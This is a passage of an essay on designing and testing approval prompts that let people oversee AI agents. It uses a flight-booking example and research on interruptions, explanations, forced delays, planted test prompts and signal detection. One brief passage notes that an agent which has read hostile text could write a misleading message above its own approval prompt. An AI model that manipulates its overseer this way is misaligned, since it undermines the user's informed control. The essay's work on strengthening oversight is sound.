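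The check marks may partly explain this, because the researchers based them on the agent's own reasoning. If that reasoning wrongly treated a requirement as met, the display still showed a check mark. With only 12 participants, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The participants were also checking answers instead of approving actions, and many of them redid the task in a browser, which few people would do every day.

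Other studies had more encouraging results. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people's confidence matched their accuracy somewhat better with the ledger than with the log, perhaps because the ledger shows recorded facts and leaves the judgment to the user. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) tested a redesigned display of coding agents' work by asking 20 people questions about ten recorded sessions. It concluded that the display helped them understand the sessions and locate errors better and faster than ordinary logs did. But Marta, unlike someone whom a researcher asks to locate an error, doesn't know whether there is one and has to decide whether to look.

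For her flight, this favours showing "leaves at 6:00" over a check mark beside "matches your preferences". She can judge the departure time herself, while the check mark shows only that the agent considered the flight a match.

### A question the user can answer

More detail doesn't help if the prompt asks the wrong question. Chromium's *You Probably Don't Need a Permission Prompt*, guidance from the project behind Google's Chrome browser, observes that people think about what they will be able to do, while prompts tend to ask about technical capabilities. It proposes that a question is useful if some people would reasonably say yes and others would reasonably say no. "Allow the payment tool?" does badly on this test, because anyone who wants to travel has to say yes. "Fly at 6:00 or at 10:15?" is a better question because travelers could reasonably choose either.

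The guidance also recommends letting people pick an item instead of answering yes or no. When a website requests a Bluetooth connection, for example, the browser shows a list of devices and the user selects one. This takes more effort than clicking "allow", but people accept it because they would have to choose a device anyway. Marta likewise has to choose a flight, and her choice can also serve as her approval.

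The text around a prompt can undermine it. According to Chromium, some websites tell visitors to click "allow" to prove they are not robots, just before the browser asks for a permission. An agent that has read hostile text could write a similarly misleading message above its own approval prompt, so the product should keep the agent's words visibly separate from the facts in the prompt. Chromium also warns that a prompt that interrupts people can carry only limited detail, so a display as full as the consent ledger should appear when the user has time to read it.

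### The moment in the user's day

In *More Harm Than Good?* (2016), Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues tested how much an interruption harms people's response to a security message. In the first of two experiments, 24 people learned which permissions a browser extension should never have, and had to pass a quiz on them. They then responded to warnings while in a brain scanner. In the three conditions, each warning appeared while they were holding a seven-digit code in memory, just after they had picked the code out of a list, or with no code task at all.

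People went against their training on 22.9% of the warnings that interrupted the memory task, 8.8% of those that followed it and 7.4% of those that came alone. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant. Moving the warning by a few seconds removed nearly all the harm from the interruption and prevented about one wrong response for every seven warnings. During interruptions, the scans showed less activity in a part of the brain that people use to recall what they have learned. The more this activity dropped in a person, the more their responses worsened.

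In the second experiment, the team worked with Google engineers to show 856 people a Chrome message during ordinary web browsing. The message offered to remove unwanted software, and each person saw it at one of nine moments. The participants thought they were helping to build an archive of videos.

| When the message appeared | Share who ignored it |
|---|---|
| While waiting for a page to load | 22% |
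| While waiting for a website to process a video | 24% |
| After watching a video | 44% |
| When the first page loaded | 45% |
| When switching to another website | 46% |
| On the way to closing the window | 74% |
| While typing | 78% |
| During a video | 79% |
| While copying a code to another page | 87% |

People responded more often during every kind of pause than at any point in the middle of a task, and most often while waiting for the computer. These figures measure whether people responded, not whether they chose well. An ignored approval prompt may do no harm, because the agent can wait. The first experiment comes closer to testing for a careless "allow", though memorizing a code and answering within a few seconds is harder than most office work. In the second experiment, people who responded during a pause moved the mouse more slowly and less directly, which the researchers interpret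 as a sign of thought.

Showing approval prompts during pauses in the user's work makes them less disruptive, but it doesn't help a user who no longer reads prompts. The agent has to wait for a pause, and the software has to recognize one. Some pauses are easy to detect without monitoring everything the user does, such as when the user opens the agent's window, sends it a message or waits for it to finish a step.

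### The moment in the agent's task

The agent could ask about the payment when it begins looking for flights or when it has found one. Similarly, phone apps can request camera access when they open or when the user wants to take a picture. Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation Beats Context*, had 473 people use mock-ups of phone apps. Each person responded to four permission requests, which came either upfront or at the point of use, with or without a sentence explaining the reason.

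People granted 74% of requests made upfront without a reason, and 92% of those made at the point of use with one. The fitted odds imply that they would grant about 81% of requests made at the point of use without a reason, and 89% of upfront requests with one. Reasons also made people feel better informed, especially when the request came upfront. Timing affected how informed they felt only when there was no reason.

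But the study had no right answers, so it can't show that people decided better. When asked afterwards what the reason was, participants recalled at least part of it in 49% of cases and gave an unrelated answer in 45%. Some may have granted the request just because it came with a reason. Also, 37% thought the phone's operating system had written the explanation, when the app's developer had written it.

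Giving a reason supplies missing information, but it may also lead the user to approve requests she should refuse. App developers benefit from a higher grant rate, and Elbitar and colleagues count it among the advantages of giving reasons. An agent's user benefits only if she would stand by the extra approvals. If Marta's agent explains that the 6 a.m. flight is "the best value", the prompt should label this as the agent's opinion and put the departure time next to it.

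Asking at the point of use may also conflict with asking at a pause. Someone who taps a camera button is already thinking about pictures, but Marta has handed the flight search to the agent and is probably in the middle of other work when it reaches the payment. The agent should therefore find actual flights first, then wait for a pause in her work before asking. The prompt should remind her what the purchase is for.

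### Making the user wait

Designers can also slow people down with a cognitive forcing function, an interface that requires some thought before the user can proceed. It is meant to prevent the quick, automatic answers that habituation and hurry encourage.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient three times in four. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after waiting 30 seconds, making their own choice, or clicking a button to request it.

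When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion from the start chose to remove the ingredient it named 64% of the time and the right one 8% of the time. With the forcing designs, those figures were 48% and 27%. People with no AI chose the right ingredient on 49% of the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad suggestions. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that a plain wait was worse than the other two.

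Over all the questions, however, forcing did not improve people's choices. They removed the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. Since they did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right, at roughly 67% instead of 72%. An agent's user would similarly catch more bad actions but refuse more good ones. People also found the forcing designs more complex, and on one measure, only those who enjoy effortful thinking clearly benefited.

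The placement of the wait also matters. Buçinca and colleagues put it before the suggestion, so that people could form their own answer and then compare. Their experiment therefore doesn't support showing the agent's proposal and disabling the "allow" button for a few seconds, which many designers would find more natural. In that design, the user has already seen the proposal when the wait begins, and she may spend the wait looking at something else. Before showing Marta any flights, the agent could ask when she would like to leave, which would be closer to what the experiment tested.

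*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of thinking first from the effect of waiting. In the experiment, 398 people wrote an essay and then looked for errors in AI-written passages. One group could have an AI assistant write text only after they had stated a position and an argument for it. Another group got the same feature after an equally long wait, whatever they had written by then. The first group used the assistant more and later checked the passages faster. They found errors about as accurately as the second group but classified them better.

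This suggests that the benefits come from what people do during a delay. The evidence is limited, because Su and colleagues recruited the wait-only group later instead of randomly assigning people to it. The task was also writing, which gives users a reason to develop their own ideas, and an approval may offer less to think about. Even requiring people to think may not help. Ghosh and colleagues found that people rated "what if" questions about an AI's plan as more helpful than questions about its assumptions, yet accepted faulty work more often after answering the "what if" questions.

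The right length for a delay is also unclear. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes earlier research in which very short waits rushed people into errors and moderate ones helped them stay in control. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) mentions a study in which delays led people to reflect more before posting on social media. Posting is closer to an agent's action, since a post is hard to take back.

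A delay inconveniences the user just as much when nothing is wrong. A 30-second delay on each of ten prompts adds five minutes, and if the user turns to other work while she waits, the end of each delay interrupts her again. Delays can also create time pressure if a fare is about to expire. A delay of hours or days is instead meant to let a temptation pass, as it did for the doctors who gave notice to withdraw their letters. A delay that long suits Marta's ban on seat upgrades better than her choice of flight.

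### Rewriting the flight prompt

Suppose Marta's agent has found the 180-euro flight at 6 a.m. and the 240-euro flight at 10:15, and has reserved a refundable room for 420 euros. A typical prompt might read:

> `Allow purchase_ticket(offer="4471", amount=180.00, card="default")?`
>
> Allow / Always allow / Deny

Everything in it is accurate, but Marta can't tell when the flight leaves, whether she could get her money back or what else she could book. If she clicks "Always allow", she also permits every later ticket purchase. A better prompt would be:

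> **Which flight to Lisbon do you want?**
>
> Your limits are 300 euros for the flight and 900 euros for the whole trip.
>
> - **The flight leaving at 6:00** costs 180 euros, with no refund if you cancel. The trip total with your room is 600 euros.
> - **The flight leaving at 10:15** costs 240 euros, with 200 euros back if you cancel. The trip total with your room is 660 euros.
>
> Insurance that refunds the fare if you fall ill costs about 10 euros (12 dollars). Add it / Leave it out
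>
> Book the 6:00 flight / Book the 10:15 flight / Book neither
>
> These prices are from the airline at 12:40 (see the offers). If you don't answer by 18:00, the agent will book nothing.

This version restates her limits and adds the fare to the cost of the room, so she doesn't have to remember an earlier step. Ordinary software fills in the times, prices and refund terms from the airline's data, and the link lets her check them. The prompt has no check marks and no preselected flight. Her answer covers one purchase, and if the price or the flight changes before the agent pays, the software asks her again.

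The prompt should appear when Marta finishes her meeting or opens the agent's window. It needs no enforced delay, because she has to compare the flights to choose one. She will take longer to answer it than the original prompt, which is reasonable for a purchase she may not be able to undo.

The agent still has some influence, since it chose which two flights to show. The order could matter too. The 6:00 flight comes first only because the list is sorted by departure time, but a hurried user might choose it because it is at the top.

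## Testing an approval scheme

The rewritten flight prompt looks better than the original, but its designer still has to find out whether it helps people make better decisions. Approval rates and prompt counts, which companies already collect, can't show this. Careful and careless users can have the same approval rate, and a prompt that frightens people into refusing good actions would lower that rate. Prompt counts fall when a company stops asking pointless questions, but also when irritated users turn prompts off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses prompts.

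Users' sense of control is also a poor guide to how well a scheme protects them. Participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* felt just as much in control under the least protective scheme as under the others, and they gave their ratings before they saw a final list of the actions that had run.

A useful test compares users' decisions with separate evidence of what they would want on reflection. A company can run four such tests, in this order:

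1. Plant harmless prompts that a careful user would refuse.
2. Check how often users refuse matching requests that they should allow.
3. Show users some of their past approvals again, when they have time to think.
4. Ask them which of their standing rules they still want.

Before the test starts, the company should write down which results would count as failure, so that it can't change the standard afterwards. In *Human review*, the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, similarly tells organizations to document their sampling method, target accuracy and acceptable tolerances when people check an AI system's decisions.

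### Planted prompts and their matches

A planted prompt shows a request that the agent never made, as in Anthropic's experiment. In a working product, the software should discard the user's answer to the planted prompt and then show the real one.

The right answer to a plant has to be beyond dispute. Fare insurance would make a bad plant for Marta, because she might welcome it. It is safer to use a request that breaks a ban she still stands by, or one that nobody would want. For each plant, the designer also writes a legitimate request that differs only in the fact that matters:

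| Planted prompt | Matching request | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the dinner on the public event page | Accept the dinner by email | Who can read the answer |
| Pay for the hotel room a second time | Pay for the hotel room | Whether she has already paid |
| Send a passport scan to an address resembling the hotel's | Send a passport scan to the hotel | Who receives it |

If the planted prompts were longer or more technical than the others, people could spot them without understanding the request. Each user should see only one prompt from a pair, chosen at random and shown at a random point in the session.

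The difficulty of spotting the planted cases can decide the result. ITPro's *Businesses are too often 'seduced' by the attractive lure of phishing tests* reports a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that employers can get whatever result they like from a phishing test by making the fake emails they send staff more or less obvious. A company testing prompts should first give the pairs to a few people with plenty of time and all the facts, and drop any pair they disagree about. It should then use the same set for the old scheme and the new one.

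Airports have long used plants to test security officers. Their software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the officer notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) compared results from 1.2 million plants at one European airport with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who spotted more plants also did better in the covert tests. However, officers spotted plants more often than real items, partly because some of the pictures looked artificial. Plants are therefore better for comparing two approval schemes than for estimating how many real mistakes users make.

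### Telling better judgement from more caution

A new prompt may lead people to refuse more plants simply because it makes them refuse more of everything. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two kinds of case apart from the readiness to raise an alarm. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. For approval prompts, let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that people refuse and *F* the share of legitimate ones. The two measures are

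*d*′ = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

*Z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. *d*′ measures discrimination and is zero when people refuse both kinds of request equally often. The criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence of danger people need before they refuse, so a lower *c* means more caution.

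The study by Hossain and colleagues supplies both shares for a conventional prompt and for their consent ledger:

| | Unsafe requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Consent ledger | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

For the conventional prompt, *Z*(0.45) is −0.126 and *Z*(0.083) is −1.383, a difference of about 1.26. In this sample, people who used the ledger were more cautious, but they also judged better. If only their caution had changed, refusing 75.8% of the unsafe requests would have meant refusing about 29% of the legitimate ones, twice as many as they did. The gain of 0.52 over the conventional prompt has a 95% range from about −0.02 to 1.06 if every answer is treated as independent. Each person gave twelve answers, so the true range is probably wider.

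Counting total errors would not have separated the two effects. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of words contained a given theme, some with recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups, but people with recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was there. Those who knew more about the task were just as susceptible. An agent that labels a flight "the best value" could shift users towards approval in the same way.

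The criterion also depends on how common unsafe requests are. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from experiments in which people searched images for a target. When targets were rare, people were much more willing to answer that there was none, but their ability to tell whether one was present hardly changed. Half the requests in the ledger study were unsafe, so its users were probably more cautious than people would be in daily use. If people kept the same *d*′ but refused only 3% of legitimate requests, they would catch about 27% of unsafe ones with the conventional prompt and 46% with the ledger.

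Without the matching requests, a company can't tell whether its approvers' caution or their judgement has changed. If Anthropic's testers also refused fewer ordinary commands late in a session, about 0.5% instead of 3%, then the whole fall in their refusals of dangerous commands, from 17% to 5%, could be due to a loss of caution alone.

The formulas fail when people refuse none or all of the requests of one kind, because *Z* is then infinite. The usual correction, which Caruso and colleagues also use, replaces a share of 0 with 1/(2*N*) and a share of 1 with 1 − 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of requests. For example, zero refusals out of 20 count as 2.5%.

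### How many plants a test needs

Suppose a company wants to know whether its own users show the same fall from 17% to 5%. It plants one prompt per person, early in the session for one group and late for the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, it needs this many plants in each group:

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

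Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two refusal rates and *p̄* is their average. For rates of 0.17 and 0.05, the average is 0.11 and the formula gives (0.867 + 0.365)²/0.0144, or about 105 plants per group. Smaller differences require far more plants. The company would need about 520 per group to detect a fall from 17% to 11%.

The test can recruit fewer people by showing each person several plants, but it then needs more plants in total because one person's answers tend to be similar. With five plants per person and a correlation of 0.2 between a person's answers, it needs 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many. Each group then needs about 190 plants and 38 people, instead of 105 people with one plant each.

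These numbers are enough to judge a scheme but not an individual user. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 plants per officer to separate strong performers from weak ones with modest reliability, and about 214 to reach the minimum reliability they recommend when the score has consequences for the person. At the airport's rate of plants in 2.9% of images, a user who answers ten prompts a day would need nearly a year to see 100 plants.

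### What plants do to the people who see them

Planted test cases can improve the attention they are supposed to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had people search for two rare letters and added extra trials that contained one of them, usually the same one. People found the frequently planted letter 79% of the time with the extra trials and 71% without them. The improvement for the other letter was small enough to be chance. People got better at finding the frequently planted letter even without feedback on their performance.

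A company that plants only fake payments may therefore make its users better at spotting bad payments but no better at spotting bad public posts. It should vary the planted prompts, keep them rare and use the same number in both schemes. It should also look separately at each person's response to their first planted prompt, since no earlier one can have influenced it. If the company stops planting prompts after the test, users may become less watchful again.

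Plants also deceive people, who deserve some protection in return. CREST's *phishing your staff*, from a British security research centre, reports that simulated phishing has training benefits but that some kinds harm people's wellbeing. Fear of punishment can also stop employees from reporting real incidents. For approval prompts, a few conditions seem reasonable:

- Users agree beforehand to occasional test prompts, without learning when they will come, and can opt out.
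- No plant imitates a frightening event, such as an emptied bank account.
- The company explains each plant once the test is over, and offers help to anyone the plant worried.
- Nobody's employer receives individual scores.

Telling users about a plant immediately would be kinder, but it would also make them watch for the next one. If a test uses only one plant per person, the company can explain it as soon as the person answers.

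### Past approvals shown again

Planted mistakes can reveal only the kinds of mistake that a designer has thought of. Nobody at the company knows that Marta hates early flights, so nobody would plant one. To find such mistakes, the software can wait for a quiet evening and ask her again about some of her recent decisions. It should show what she could have known at the time and hide her original answer and how things turned out. The sample should include a few refusals, since she may regret those too. It should also be short, or she will click through the review as she did the prompts.

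The sample should include extra costly or irreversible actions, but the company then has to correct for this when it estimates the overall regret rate. Suppose users gave 1,000 approvals, 50 of them for irreversible actions. The company asks users again about all 50 of those and 50 of the other 950, and they regret ten in the first group and one in the second. The raw regret rate is 11%. But the one regret in the second group represents about 19 among the 950, so the estimate for all approvals is (10 + 19)/1,000, or 2.9%. The rate for irreversible actions is 20%, which should concern the company more.

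Some answers will change for no particular reason. To measure how many, the company can ask about the same decisions a third time, again without time pressure. If 14% of the original decisions differ from the first review and 6% of answers differ between the two reviews, haste at the original prompt can explain only about eight of the 14 percentage points.

### Rules that users no longer want

An outdated rule may never produce a prompt, so the first three tests can miss it. The company can show users each standing rule with some of the actions it recently allowed or blocked, and ask whether they would set it today. With the same consent as for plants, the company can also include one rule that the user never set. A user who keeps that rule probably isn't reading the others.

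The results show how fast rules go stale. If users set 200 rules eight weeks ago and no longer want 30 of them, including any they have already deleted, they still want 85%. The weekly rate is then −ln(0.85)/8, or about 2%. At that rate, and with the other figures from the earlier renewal example, users should review such rules about every four and a half weeks.

### Signs of failure and what to change

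| Sign | Likely problem | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Users miss plants from the first prompt on, even when they aren't busy | The prompt leaves out the deciding fact | Show the fact in plain words |
| Users catch fewer plants as harmless prompts accumulate | Habituation | Stop asking about harmless actions, and make serious prompts look different |
| Users miss more plants in the middle of other work | Interruption | Hold the prompt until a pause |
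| Refusals of plants and of matching requests rise together, with no gain in *d*′ | The prompt alarms people without informing them | Replace the warnings with facts |
| Users catch the plants but regret many real approvals | The plants are too easy, or the prompt ignores personal taste | Write harder plants, and let users choose between options |
| Users regret actions that ran without a prompt | A rule or an automated reviewer lets too much through | Narrow the rule, or send those actions to the user |
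| Users reject many of their own rules on review | Stale approvals | Add expiry dates, and ask again when the facts change |
| Users turn prompts off or allow whole classes of action | Too many prompts | Offer narrow rules, and use automated review for minor actions |

Several of these problems can occur together, so the company should give each change to a random half of its users and compare them with the rest. It also needs new planted test items for each round. At the airport, the share of planted images that officers spotted rose over four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the officers had become better at their work or had learned to recognize the images.
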